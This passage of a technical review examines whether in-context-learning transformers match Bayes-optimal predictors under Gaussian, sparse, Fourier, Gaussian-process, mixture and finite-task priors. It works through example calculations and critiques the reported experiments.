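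In the one-dimensional example, the matrix XᵀX + λI from the ridge formula is the number 5.25. The procedure for the mean starts at w = 0 and repeatedly replaces w with w + 0.1 × (4.8 − 5.25w). Its first three values are 0.48, 0.708 and 0.816, and it converges to 0.914. For the variance at x = 1, the second copy of the procedure uses 5 in place of 4.8. Its first three values are 0.5, 0.738 and 0.850, and it converges to 0.952. The examples therefore reduce the variance by 0.952, from 1.25 to 0.298. Stopping after three steps would give a variance of 0.40. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. A final feed-forward stage then turns the mean and variance into probabilities for the output bins, which adds an error that shrinks as the bins get finer.

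This proves that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds something similar, Kang and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 bins on linear regression in 5 dimensions. They scored each network by total variation distance, which is zero for identical distributions and one for distributions that do not overlap. The distance fell roughly as a power of the number of layers and of the number of bins.

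That trend supports their account, but the linear experiment is a weak test of how the network handles uncertainty about the weights. The prompts held 128 to 512 examples, and the noise variance was 0.2. With so many examples for 5 weights, the remaining uncertainty adds only about 4% to the predictive variance at 128 examples and 1% at 512. A predictor that ignored it would be within about 0.01 of the exact distribution in total variation. Ridge regression and least squares also give almost identical predictions at these lengths. The experiment mainly tests whether the network gets the mean and the noise level right.

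The design also helped the networks considerably. Kang and colleagues hard-coded the step that turns a mean and a variance into a Gaussian, apart from two scaling factors that some networks could learn. They also kept many of the attention weights in the pattern their proof requires. An ordinary transformer, such as that of Agarwal and colleagues, has to learn the bell shape in training.

Kang and colleagues report numerical results for a harder problem than linear regression, in which the task is a smooth nonlinear function drawn from a Gaussian process. In 16 dimensions with 256 examples, the true output fell inside the network's 90% interval 89.0% of the time with 8 layers, 90.1% with 16 and 90.5% with 32. These figures are very close to the target, but they are averages over many prompts, so intervals that are too wide for some prompts can offset intervals that are too narrow for others.

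## Sparse, Fourier, Gaussian-process and discrete priors

Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior mean is also the most probable weight vector, and without noise it is the shortest vector that fits the prompt. A network could follow any of these rules and give the same answers, so Gaussian regression can't show which one it uses. Under other priors, the rules give different answers.

Panwar and colleagues ran the widest set of such tests. They trained a separate transformer on each family of functions, usually with 12 layers and 500,000 steps of 64 prompts, and averaged its error over 1,280 test prompts without noise. They compared the transformers with three kinds of reference. For some priors they could compute the posterior mean exactly, so any difference from it is a gap to the Bayes-optimal predictor. For others they estimated the posterior mean by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which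 averages many samples from the posterior, so a difference may come from the sampler. For the rest they used a method designed for the problem, so agreement shows only that the transformer does as well as that method.

| Family | Prior | Reference | Kind of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed covariance | Gaussian weights, larger in some directions than others | Least squares adjusted for the unequal variances | Exact |
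| Sparse | 3 of 20 weights are non-zero | Lasso | Strong baseline |
| Sign vector | Each of 20 weights is +1 or −1 | Fit whose largest entry is as small as possible | Strong baseline; MCMC in 8 dimensions |
| Low rank | 100 weights form a 10 × 10 matrix of rank one | Fit with the smallest sum of singular values | Strong baseline; MCMC for 4 × 4 matrices |
| Fourier series | 21 Gaussian coefficients | Least squares on sines and cosines | Exact |
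| Random Fourier features | Gaussian coefficients on fixed random cosines | Least squares on those cosines | Exact |
| Products of two inputs | Gaussian coefficients on 20 fixed products | Least squares on those products | Exact |
| Haar wavelets | Gaussian coefficients on 16 step-shaped functions | Least squares on those functions | Exact |

### Linear functions with structured weights

In the first four families the function is still y = wᵀx, and only the prior on w changes.

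The skewed prior gives the weights a covariance matrix Σ whose eigenvalues fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The posterior mean is the vector that fits the examples and minimizes wᵀΣ⁻¹w, which penalizes weight in low-variance directions more heavily. For the single example x = (3, 4), y = 10, equal variances gave the weights (1.2, 1.6). If the second weight has a prior variance of only 1/4, the posterior mean becomes about (2.31, 0.77). The transformer's error followed the exact predictor's very closely, and its implied weights were almost identical to the exact ones at every prompt length. This is good evidence for the approximation view, because a network that ran ordinary least squares would not have matched the exact predictor.

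For the sparse prior, Panwar and colleagues drew 20 Gaussian weights and set 17 of them, chosen at random, to zero. They considered the posterior mean intractable and compared the network with Lasso, with its penalty tuned on separate data. Lasso returns the most probable weights under a different prior, the Laplace distribution. The network's error curve closely followed Lasso's and was lower than that of least squares.

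The exact Bayes-optimal prediction can be computed here, however, and it is much better than Lasso's. In a smaller case with three weights, only one of them non-zero, the example x = (1, 2, 3), y = 4 leaves the candidates (4, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 4/3). For a second input (2, 1, 1) they predict 8, 2 and 1.33, so the second output identifies the correct one. With three non-zero weights among 20, there are 1,140 possible sets of positions. Averaging over these sets to get the posterior mean takes little computation, and from the fourth example on only the true set fits. The Bayes-optimal error is therefore zero after four examples. The guarantee that Panwar and colleagues cite for convex methods such as Lasso needs about 15 examples, and in the case they plot, the network's implied weights show the sparse pattern only after more than ten. Between four and ten examples, then, a network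 that matches Lasso has a considerably larger error than the Bayes-optimal predictor.

There are 2²⁰ sign vectors, about a million, and for a random input they all produce different outputs. One noiseless example therefore identifies the right vector, or two if rounding makes the first ambiguous. The baseline, which keeps the largest entry as small as possible, needs more than ten examples. The network's implied weights also began to look like signs only after more than ten. With shorter prompts they were close to the least-squares weights. The exact posterior has already concentrated on one vector at those lengths, which rules out Panwar and colleagues' conjecture that both sets of weights are near zero because the posterior is still near the prior. The exact predictor has to compare a million candidates to several decimal places, though, and gradient descent is unlikely to find such a procedure.

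In the low-rank family, the network beat its baseline but needed 24 layers to do so. A rank-one 10 × 10 matrix has 19 free parameters, so 20 noiseless examples determine it, whereas the baseline's guarantee requires 57. The network's performance is somewhere between the baseline's and the optimal predictor's, but the comparison doesn't show where.

The MCMC checks cover smaller versions of the sign-vector and low-rank problems. The network's errors agreed well with the sampler's and were sometimes slightly lower. Panwar and colleagues attribute this to the sampler, and they must be right, because no predictor has a lower expected error than the true posterior mean. They used the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which follows gradients and is poorly suited to a prior on isolated points. In 8 dimensions there are only 256 sign vectors, so listing them all would have given an exact reference.

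Panwar and colleagues also tested whether transformers share a restriction of the convex methods, which are guaranteed to work only if the allowed weight vectors are corners of a convex shape. They used vectors that violate this condition, each made of ten entries from {−2, −1, 1, 2} written out twice. The network did better on these than another network did on sign vectors. But the repetition leaves only ten unknowns, so least squares on the summed input pairs solves the problem after ten examples, and this alone may explain the better result.

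### Fourier series and the preference for low frequencies

Neural networks trained in the ordinary way tend to fit the slowly varying part of a function first. Panwar and colleagues asked whether a transformer has a similar preference when it learns from a prompt. Their functions take one number x between −5 and 5:

f(x) = a₀ + Σ (aₙ cos(nπx/5) + bₙ sin(nπx/5)), summed over n = 1 to 10.

All 21 coefficients are independent standard normal variables. Because f is linear in the coefficients, the exact posterior mean is again a minimum-norm least-squares solution, this time with sines and cosines as the features. The 12-layer network came close to this solution, at least for short prompts, and networks with 18 and 21 layers came much closer.

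To find out which frequencies the network was using, they fixed a prompt, collected predictions at many new inputs and applied a discrete Fourier transform, which splits a series of values into its frequencies. The strength of frequency n is aₙ² + bₙ². They prompted the network with functions with no frequency above 4. After 2 examples, all ten frequencies had similar strengths, but after 21, the strengths above frequency 4 were close to zero. The exact predictor showed the same pattern.

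A short calculation shows why it should. After one example (x₁, y₁), the minimum-norm solution is y₁ times the vector of sines and cosines at x₁, divided by that vector's squared length. The squared length is 1 + 10 = 11, since cos² + sin² = 1 at each frequency. This gives

aₙ = y₁ cos(nπx₁/5)/11 and bₙ = y₁ sin(nπx₁/5)/11,

so aₙ² + bₙ² = (y₁/11)² at every frequency. The prior treats the frequencies alike, and one example gives no reason to change that. With 21 examples there are as many equations as coefficients, and the solution drops the frequencies that the function lacks.

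They then trained another network on ten equally likely families, where family M contains the frequencies from 1 to M, so frequency 1 occurs in every family and frequency 10 in only one. With few examples this network clearly favoured low frequencies, and with enough examples it recovered the true maximum frequency.

The Bayes-optimal predictor has the same preference. Panwar and colleagues rescaled the outputs so that no family would dominate. If the rescaling gives all families the same output variance, a single example doesn't favour any of them, and the posterior mean is the plain average of the ten families' answers. Family M divides by M + 1 instead of 11, so the amplitude at frequency n is proportional to

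1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/11.

The sum is 2.02 for frequency 1 and 0.09 for frequency 10, a ratio of 22. The preference for low frequencies comes entirely from how often each frequency occurs across the families, and is not present within any single family.

If this account is right, reversing the mixture should reverse the preference. Panwar and colleagues trained a network on five families that all contained frequency 5, while only one of them contained frequency 1. On short prompts, the network favoured frequencies near 5.

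They conclude that transformers add no bias of their own. Their results support this for networks that have learned the training distribution, but training converged much more slowly on the high-frequency mixture than on the low-frequency one, and with ten frequencies it failed altogether. The exact predictor for the high-frequency mixture is no more complicated, so gradient descent itself seems to be biased, which affects whether a network reaches the Bayes-optimal predictor at all.

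### Where the match depends on size or breaks down

The remaining families also use least squares on fixed features as the exact reference, but the network has to store the features in its weights. When the features were 20 products of input pairs, chosen once from 210, the network came close to the exact predictor but needed slightly more examples to converge. It did better than Lasso fitted to all 210 products, so it had learned which 20 to use.

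Haar wavelets are step-shaped functions on the interval from 0 to 1. Linear combinations of the 16 used here give every function that is constant on each sixteenth of the interval. When the coefficients are independent Gaussians, the function's values on the 16 pieces are also independent. The Bayes-optimal predictor therefore repeats the output of an earlier example from the same sixteenth, or predicts zero if there is none. After 32 examples, the standard 12-layer network had an error of 0.18, compared with 0.07 for the Bayes-optimal predictor. A network with 24 layers and twice the width matched the Bayes-optimal predictor.

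Panwar and colleagues tested random Fourier features, each of which is the cosine of a random projection of the input. They drew the projections once and kept them fixed throughout training. The network did well with inputs of 1 and 4 dimensions, even with many features. In 10 dimensions, its error was far above the exact predictor's and hardly improved after about 15 examples. One likely reason is that the projections grow with the dimension. The angle inside the cosine varies by about 1 radian in one dimension and by more than 3 radians in ten dimensions, so the functions oscillate much faster. Panwar and colleagues do not report results for larger networks on this family, so it is unclear whether size would have helped.

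### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel κ(x, x′) sets the covariance between the values at x and x′, and it usually shrinks with distance so that nearby inputs have similar outputs. Given n examples with noise variance σ², the posterior predictive is Gaussian with

mean = kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance = κ(x, x) + σ² − kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹k,

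where G holds the kernel values between the examples and k those between the examples and the new input.

Suppose κ(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), σ² = 0.25, and the only example is an output of 1 at x = 0. At x = 1 the kernel value is 0.607, so the predictive mean is 0.607/1.25 = 0.485 and the variance is 1.25 − 0.368/1.25 = 0.956. At x = 3 the example has almost no influence, so the mean is near 0 and the variance is near 1.25. A transformer has to reproduce this increase in variance as well as the mean.

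Müller and colleagues tested this with log loss. They drew inputs from the unit cube and had the network predict a distribution over bins that were equally probable under the prior. In their plots, the network's mean and interval after two examples were nearly identical to the exact ones. On data sets of up to 2,000 examples, the gap between the network and the Bayes-optimal predictor was small, and it shrank as they trained the network on more data sets.

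Users of Gaussian processes rarely know the right kernel, so they also put a prior on its settings, such as how quickly the function varies. The posterior predictive then has no closed form. Müller and colleagues compared their transformer with two standard approximations, one that picks the single best setting and one that samples settings with NUTS. The transformer had a lower log loss than both, and it was more than 200 times faster than the first and at least 1,000 times faster than the second. Log loss ranks the methods by their distance from the exact posterior predictive even when that can't be computed, but the size of the transformer's remaining gap is unknown.

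Kang and colleagues' layer-by-layer construction also covers Gaussian processes, with the kernel value κ as the attention weight between two inputs. They trained networks of this form on functions of two inputs, with 64 to 128 examples per prompt. The total variation distance from the exact predictive distribution fell steadily with more layers and with more output bins, as it had for linear regression.

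The construction also implies that a step size that works for one prompt length can fail at another. In the one-dimensional ridge example, the procedure replaced w with w + 0.1 × (4.8 − 5.25w), which multiplies the error by 1 − 0.525 at each step. Adding examples raises the coefficient 5.25. If it reached 25, the multiplier would be −1.5, and the estimate would move further from the answer at every layer. Kang and colleagues trained 32-layer networks on prompts of 64 to 128 examples and tested them on 40 to 200. With plain kernel weights, the error rose sharply outside the training range. Dividing the weights by their sum, as standard attention does, kept the error stable.

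### Discrete priors

In the shuffled-symbol task of Agarwal and colleagues, the Bayes-optimal prediction is uniform over the outputs, out of 20, that are still unused, so its entropy falls from log₂(20) = 4.32 bits before any example to 1 bit when two options remain. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer with 6 layers and 2.67 million parameters for 150,000 steps and tested it on 2,000 new shufflings. The entropy of its predictions differed from the Bayes-optimal value by 0.003 bits on average.

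They describe this error as smaller than single-precision numerical noise, but it is thousands of times larger than the rounding error. Single-precision arithmetic stores a number near 4 to within about 0.0000005, and they computed the exact posterior in double precision, where rounding is smaller still. The network is still very accurate.

Entropy alone is a weak check, because a uniform distribution over the wrong symbols would pass. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared whole distributions. The KL divergence was 0.00082 nats for symbols that had not yet appeared in the prompt, and below 0.000001 for repeated ones, where the network only has to look up the answer. They report a total variation distance of 0.027 for new symbols. Under the usual definition, that distance would imply a KL divergence of at least 0.0015, which is more than they report, so they probably left out the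 usual factor of one half. The deviation is small under either definition.

The divergence on new symbols is about 40 times smaller than the 0.034 nats that the same group found for regression. But the shuffling task needs only part of Bayes' rule. Each example either rules out an option or leaves it untouched, so the network never has to weigh more and less plausible hypotheses against each other. It only has to keep track of which outputs have been used. In a separate comparison of architectures, a recurrent network came within 0.009 bits and a transformer within 0.007, while a feed-forward network without attention or memory was off by 1.85.

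Graded evidence does matter in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024), which adds noise to the outputs of functions drawn from large but finite sets. Because the sets are finite, the posterior can be computed as a weighted sum. One prior contains only step functions, each with one jump of varying height and position, yet both the trained network and the exact posterior gave smooth predictions. If the examples show outputs near 0 up to x = 0.4 and near 1 from x = 0.6, steps that jump anywhere in between fit equally well. At x = 0.55, three quarters of them have jumped, so the posterior mean is 0.75, and it rises in an almost straight line across the interval. A network that picked the single best-fitting step would have predicted a jump.

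The agreement was weaker on improbable prompts. With a prior that also allowed downward steps, Müller and colleagues built prompts that the step functions explained less and less well. The network stayed close to the exact posterior on the likelier prompts, but on the least likely ones it fell back to something like repeating the output of the nearest example, even though the exact posterior still had a definite answer. The training loss weights each prompt by its probability, so errors on very rare prompts add almost nothing to it. The longest training run they tried covered about 26 million prompts, so a kind of prompt with a probability of one in a billion would probably not have occurred in it.

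## Mixtures of task families: averaging or selecting

Most of the priors so far contain one kind of function. When a prior mixes several families of functions, both the family and the task within it are unknown. A predictor could pick the most plausible family and use that family's method, or it could average the predictions of all families, weighted by their plausibility.

### The mixture formula

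Suppose the experimenter picks family i with probability αᵢ and then draws a task θ from that family's own prior pᵢ(θ). Bayes' rule, applied to the family and the task together, splits the posterior into two factors:

p(i, θ | D) = p(i | D) · p(θ | i, D).

Within one family, averaging over θ gives that family's own Bayes-optimal prediction, mᵢ(x, D). Averaging over the families then gives the Bayes-optimal prediction for the mixture under squared error:

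m(x, D) = Σ βᵢ mᵢ(x, D), with βᵢ = αᵢ pᵢ(D) / Σ αⱼ pⱼ(D).

Here pᵢ(D) is the family's *evidence*, the probability of the prompt's outputs averaged over all of its tasks:

pᵢ(D) = ∫ p(y₁ | x₁, θ) · p(y₂ | x₂, θ) · … · pᵢ(θ) dθ.

A family gets a high weight only if more than one of its tasks fits the prompt, because the weight depends on how well all its tasks fit on average. For log loss, the Bayes-optimal predictor uses the same weights to average the families' whole predictive distributions.

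Suppose the weight vector is (3, w₂) or (−3, w₂) with equal probability, where w₂ is standard normal and the outputs have no noise. The prompt has one example, x = (0.1, 1) with y = 0.5. In the first family the output is 0.3 + w₂, so w₂ must be 0.2. In the second it is −0.3 + w₂, so w₂ must be 0.8. The normal density at 0.2 is exp((0.8² − 0.2²)/2) = 1.35 times the density at 0.8, so the first family has posterior probability 1.35/2.35 = 0.574.

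At the new input (1, 0), the first family predicts 3 and the second predicts −3. The Bayes-optimal prediction is 0.574 × 3 − 0.426 × 3 = 0.447, which no task in the prior can produce there. Selecting the more probable family gives 3, which is right 57% of the time and off by 6 otherwise, so the expected squared error is 15.3, compared with 8.8 for the average. Both rules give 0.5 at (0.1, 1), the input already in the prompt, so testing there cannot distinguish them.

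### Two families with opposite weights

Panwar and colleagues ran this experiment in 10 dimensions. The first weight was 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the other nine were standard normal. They trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts of 10 noiseless examples and compared it with the exact mixture predictor and with the exact predictor for each family alone.

The transformer's error was almost identical to the mixture predictor's at every prompt length, whichever family the prompt came from. Its implied weights also matched the mixture predictor's. The predictor for the wrong family got worse as the prompt grew, because a wrong first weight forces the other nine to compensate. A second network, trained on prompts of 20 examples, gave the same result.

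On many of these prompts, however, selecting and averaging give nearly the same answer. For this prior, the more probable family is the wrong one in about 24% of prompts with one example, 13% with two and 4% with four. Agreement with the averaging predictor on longer prompts is therefore weak evidence that a transformer averages, and prompts with only a few examples provide most of the evidence for telling the two apart.

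Panwar and colleagues also built prompts that leave the family uncertain at any length. They set the first coordinate of every input to zero, so the outputs do not depend on the first weight and give no evidence about the family. They then recovered the network's implied weights by querying it at ordinary inputs. The first weight stayed near 0 at every prompt length, whereas it would have been 3 or −3 if the network had selected a family.

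They repeated the test with a network trained on a mixture in which the family with weight 3 had probability 2/3. The Bayes-optimal first weight is now 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 3 = 1, and the network's was about 1. This result is stronger than the first because a network that selected the best-fitting family, but split ties evenly, would pass the first test but give a weight of 0 here. To reach 1, a network must take into account how often each family occurred in training.

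These results only partly support Panwar and colleagues' view that a network needs no separate stage to recognize the family, because the weights βᵢ are themselves a form of recognition. Their tests rule out a network that commits to one family, but a network that computed each family's answer separately and then blended them would pass every test.

### Unlike families

Panwar and colleagues also mixed families without computing the exact mixture predictor. In one mixture, half the prompts come from dense linear functions, with 20 Gaussian weights, and half from sparse ones, with 3 non-zero weights. For this mixture, they used a network trained on one family alone as the reference.

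The mixture network performed about as well as the dense-only network and least squares on dense prompts, and about as well as the sparse-only network and Lasso on sparse prompts. Each single-family network did much worse on the other family's prompts. The pattern held for mixtures of dense functions with either sign vectors or decision trees, and for mixtures of decision trees with small neural networks.

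The Bayes-optimal predictor for a mixture has to infer the task family from the prompt, so it should do somewhat worse than a predictor that already knows the family, at least on short prompts. A network trained on a mixture of dense, sparse and sign-vector functions was slightly worse on sparse and sign-vector prompts than networks trained on a single family, and caught up before 20 examples. Panwar and colleagues regard this as consistent with posterior weighting, but a network that sometimes selected the wrong family on short prompts would show the same shortfall.

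The single-family reference is also too lenient. On sparse prompts, the exact mixture predictor and the exact predictor for the sparse family alone both have no error after four examples, because those examples are also enough to identify the family. The sparse-only network and Lasso need many more examples. Comparing the network with these references shows that mixing the families hurt its performance little, but does not measure its gap to the Bayes-optimal predictor.

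Training did not always produce a network that could handle both families. When Panwar and colleagues first mixed dense and sparse functions in equal shares, the network behaved like least squares on both. The outputs have a variance of 20 for dense functions and 3 for sparse ones, so the dense family dominated the squared error. Rescaling the outputs to equal variance fixed this, as did raising the share of sparse prompts to 87%, which makes the two families contribute almost equally (0.13 × 20 = 2.6 and 0.87 × 3 = 2.6). With the 87% share but without the usual start on easier problems, the network had still not learned the sparse family after 500,000 steps. Its error on sparse prompts then dropped suddenly, and by 800,000 steps it had learned both families.

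Another apparent failure has a Bayesian explanation. Panwar and colleagues trained a network on dense functions and sign vectors, then tested it with all outputs scaled down to unit variance. The network treated every prompt like a dense function and no longer solved the sign-vector prompts. The exact mixture predictor would also switch to least squares, because scaling turns weights of ±1 into about ±0.22. The sign-vector family does not contain such weights, so its evidence is zero after a few examples. Panwar and colleagues suggest instead that the network may not be robust to unfamiliar prompts.

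### The case for selection

Bai and colleagues interpret the same ability as algorithm selection. One of their constructions scores candidate methods on held-out examples and outputs a weighted average of those that score within a small margin of the best, so "selection" is a slightly misleading name. It sets the weights using errors on the held-out examples, whereas the mixture formula uses the evidence and the prior.

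Bai and colleagues apply this to linear regression with several possible noise levels. The exact predictor averages one ridge regression per noise level, with weights that depend on the prompt in a complicated way. Their construction avoids computing those weights. They prove that for long prompts in high dimensions its loss is within a constant times (log K / N)^(1/3) of the Bayes-optimal loss, for K noise levels and N examples. With two noise levels and 20 examples, this bound is 0.33 times the constant. At the larger noise level in their experiment, the noise alone contributes 0.125 to the loss, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that length.

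The trained network faced noise with a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5 and came close to the Bayes error at both levels. After 20 examples, it also did better than ridge regression with any fixed penalty. Networks trained on only one noise level did well at that level but worse at the other.

Mixtures of noise levels barely distinguish averaging from selecting, because the candidate predictions are so close. In the one-dimensional prompt with the examples (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8), a penalty of 0.01 gives a weight of 0.958 and a penalty of 0.25 gives 0.914. At x = 1, a predictor that selects the more probable noise level is therefore at most 0.022 away from the average, which adds less than 0.0005 to the squared error. The other example, regression mixed with classification, separates the two rules even less. A single output other than 0 or 1 rules out classification, and a single output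 of exactly 0 or 1 almost rules out regression with continuous outputs, so the posterior puts almost all its weight on one family after one example.

Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023) compared the two rules in *Transformers Can Optimally Learn Regression Mixture Models*. Their prior is a fixed list of 5 to 30 weight vectors in 20 dimensions, each of length √20, and the outputs have noise of variance 1. The selecting rule picks the listed vector with the smallest squared error on the prompt, and the averaging rule is the posterior mean. They measured the squared distance between a 12-layer transformer's predictions and those of each rule for prompts of 1 to 60 examples. The posterior mean with the true list was the closest at every list size they tried, and it was also closer than versions of both rules that used vectors estimated from data.

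Here, too, short prompts best distinguish the two rules. If the 30 vectors point in random directions, an average of 2.8 of the 29 wrong vectors fit a single example better than the true vector does. After four examples the average is 0.05, and the two rules almost always agree.

Pathak and colleagues also prove that a transformer can compute the posterior mean for such a list exactly. In their construction, the network stores the vectors, computes the sum of squared errors Sⱼ of each one on the prompt, and converts the sums into posterior probabilities:

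βⱼ = exp(−Sⱼ/(2σ²)) / Σ exp(−Sₗ/(2σ²)).

This is a softmax, which standard attention uses to turn scores into weights. Selecting is the limit as σ² goes to zero and the largest weight approaches 1. Averaging is therefore no harder for a transformer to express than selecting.

The trained transformer matched the exact rules much less closely without noise. One noiseless example is enough to identify the vector, so the exact rules have essentially no error. The transformer's error was several orders of magnitude larger, so Pathak and colleagues left the exact rules out of their noiseless plots.

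### Retrieving a known task or learning a new one

Large language models sometimes seem to use in-context examples only to recall a task they already know, and sometimes to learn a new one. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, derive both behaviours from a single mixture posterior. Their prior consists of groups of linear tasks, each with a typical weight vector, Gaussian variation around it and its own typical inputs. The posterior is also a mixture of Gaussians, in which the examples change each group's probability and shift its centre towards the weights that fit the prompt.

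Lin and Lee show that, under mild assumptions, re-weighting dominates when there are few examples. The predictor then moves towards the typical task of one group, which looks like retrieval. With many examples, the shift dominates, and the predictor can learn a task unlike any group's typical one. A predictor that seems to select a known task can therefore be averaging with one weight close to 1.

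The two effects can also work against each other. Consider a simplified version with two equally likely groups. Group A has inputs centred on 1 and slopes centred on 1, and group B has both centred on −1. The inputs have variance 1, the slopes have variance 0.25, and the noise has variance 4. Now take an unusual task with inputs near 1 and a slope of −1, and let every example be (1, −1). At the new input 1, the Bayes predictor for this prior gives:

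| Examples | Probability of group A | Prediction | Squared error against −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 3.10 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 3.34 |
| 10 | nearly 1 | 0.23 | 1.51 |

The first example raises the error, because its input is stronger evidence for group A than its noisy output is for group B. Later examples lower group A's centre. Lin and Lee suggest that this explains "early ascent", the rise and later fall in error that researchers have seen in language models as they add examples. It can occur only on particular tasks, because another example never raises the Bayes-optimal predictor's error averaged over the prior.

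They also derived the new prediction that examples with wrong or random labels should help a language model when there are just enough of them for it to retrieve the right task, but hurt once it starts to fit the labels. They observed this in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4, among others. This support is only qualitative, because nobody knows these models' priors.

### Three families of sequences

In October 2026, Feder and Urbanke tested a mixture with log loss, where the network must blend whole distributions. They trained transformers on sequences over 64 symbols, drawn in equal shares from three families of Markov chains, without family labels. In the first family, each symbol encodes the states of two independent chains. In the second, all rows of the transition matrix share an unknown preference for certain symbols, and in the third they share no such preference. They compared the transformers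 with the exact mixture predictor.

The table shows the gap to the Bayes-optimal predictor, in bits, for the prediction after four symbols, on 1,024 new sequences per family. Each network was trained on 19.2 million sequences.

| Network | First training run | Second training run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.0197 | 0.0190 |
| 4 layers | 0.0052 | 0.0025 |

Feder and Urbanke did not compare the networks with a selecting predictor, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how one would do. They computed the exact added loss from not knowing the family, which is 0.102 bits over the first three predictions and 0.176 over the first four. The fourth prediction therefore accounts for 0.073 bits, which is the average divergence between the forecast of the true family and that of the mixture. A predictor that committed to one family would probably differ from the mixture forecast by a similar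 amount. The gap between the four-layer networks and the mixture forecast is 14 to 29 times smaller.

The gap varied more from family to family for the two-layer networks. Their total gap over the first four predictions averaged about 0.035 bits across the families, but it was 0.105 and 0.131 bits on sequences with the shared preference and close to zero or negative on the rest. A network that gave the shared-preference family too little weight would produce this pattern, because it would predict that family worse and the others slightly better.

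Even an infinitely long sequence does not always reveal the family. Feder and Urbanke prove that for 16/27 of the prior (about 59%), two families remain possible because both can generate the same transition matrix. Selecting one would be a guess, but a harmless one, since both families' forecasts converge to that matrix. The choice between averaging and selecting again matters only early in the sequence.

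### Where the test is still missing

A prompt distinguishes averaging from selecting when at least two families remain plausible and their predictions differ at the new input. Panwar et al. and Pathak et al. tested such prompts on linear functions, and both found averaging. Pathak et al. report that their findings also hold for polynomials and for neural networks with two hidden layers. For mixtures of linear functions and decision trees, the exact mixture predictor is hard to obtain because the evidence of the tree family is hard to compute. A weaker test that avoids this calculation would use short prompts on which a linear-only network and a tree-only network disagree sharply. An averaging network should often answer somewhere between them, while a selecting network should stay close to one of them.

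## A finite set of training tasks: which prior the model uses

Pathak and colleagues trained transformers on a fixed list of at most 30 weight vectors, and the networks matched the posterior mean over that list. With a list of thousands, the posterior mean over the list still gives the lowest possible training loss, but networks trained on long lists end up close to ridge regression instead. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether such networks should still be called Bayesian.

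### The memorizing predictor for regression

For a list of equally likely weight vectors wᵢ, the memorizing predictor is the posterior mean that Pathak and colleagues used. It estimates the weights as

ŵ = Σ βᵢ wᵢ, with βᵢ proportional to exp(−Sᵢ/(2σ²)),

where Sᵢ is the sum of squared errors that wᵢ makes on the prompt. With no examples, ŵ is the plain average of the list.

In a one-dimensional example, the prompt is (1, 1.2), (2, 1.8), the noise variance is 0.25, and the memorizing predictor's list contains the weights −1, 0.5 and 1.5. Their squared errors on the prompt are 19.28, 1.13 and 1.53, which gives them probabilities of about 0, 0.69 and 0.31 and an estimated weight of 0.81. Ridge regression estimates 0.914. If the prompt contains each example ten times, the ridge estimate rises to 0.955, close to the least-squares value of 0.96. The memorizing predictor's estimate falls to 0.50,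 because 0.5 fits slightly better than 1.5 and the list contains no weight closer to 0.96. Extra examples can therefore make the memorizing predictor worse on a task outside its list.

### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues drew lists of up to 2²⁰ vectors (about a million) from a standard normal distribution in 8 dimensions. Each training sequence had up to 16 examples, generated from one vector in the list with fresh inputs and noise of variance 0.25. Their main network had 8 layers and was trained on 128 million sequences. They compared it with both exact predictors, on tasks from the list and on new tasks drawn from the Gaussian.

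When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network had almost the same error as the memorizing predictor on those tasks and much higher error than ridge regression on new ones. With more training tasks, its error approached ridge regression's on both training and new tasks. The memorizing predictor also approaches ridge regression as the training tasks fill the task space, but much more slowly, so the network's error on new tasks was much lower than the memorizing predictor's.

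This change was gradual. To look for a sharper boundary, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of training sequences while keeping each list of tasks the same. For shorter lists, the extra data brought the network closer to the memorizing predictor. The effect reversed between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, and for longer lists the extra data brought the network closer to ridge regression, even on the listed tasks. The list length at which the effect reverses is the *task-diversity threshold*. The threshold was in the same place when they doubled the number of training steps instead of the batch size.

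By a rough calculation, the nearest of 2¹⁵ listed vectors in 8 dimensions is typically at a squared distance of about 0.9 from a new vector. After 15 examples, ridge regression has an excess squared error of about 0.3, so the memorizing predictor is still much worse on new tasks. On a listed task, however, the memorizing predictor has usually identified the right vector by then and has almost no excess error. A network that follows ridge regression on listed tasks has an excess error of about 0.3, which is more than the noise variance. Because the two predictors differ this much at the threshold, the network's match with ridge regression is informative.

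Panwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own networks. At the end of training, networks with up to 2⁶ tasks agreed with the memorizing predictor, those with 2¹² or more agreed with ridge regression, and those in between agreed with neither. Their upper boundary of 2¹² tasks is lower than the threshold because it is based on how close a network is to ridge regression after one training run, whereas the threshold is based on the direction in which more data moves the network. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same shift from memorizing to generalizing in linear regression and in a task about drawing balls from urns.

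Raventós and colleagues also compared the networks' weights by averaging those of a 4-layer network trained on a finite list of tasks with those of one trained on unlimited tasks. The averaged network usually still works if the two networks have found essentially the same solution. Its training loss was nearly the same as that of the two original networks when the list had about 2¹³ tasks or more, but much higher when the list was shorter.

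### Tasks between the listed ones

A network could do well near the listed vectors and badly elsewhere, and an average over new tasks might not reveal this. Raventós and colleagues therefore tested tasks on a path between two listed vectors wᵢ and wⱼ. They mixed the two in proportions α and 1 − α and rescaled the result to the average length of the pair. Without rescaling, the midpoint would be too short to be a typical task. Two random vectors in 8 dimensions are roughly perpendicular and each have a squared length of about 8, so the rescaled midpoint is at a squared distance of about 4.7 from each of them.

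With 2⁵ tasks, the network's error followed the memorizing predictor's along the whole path, and both were much worse than ridge regression in the middle. With 2¹⁰ tasks, the network did better than the memorizing predictor in the middle but not as well as ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ tasks, it matched ridge regression everywhere on the path.

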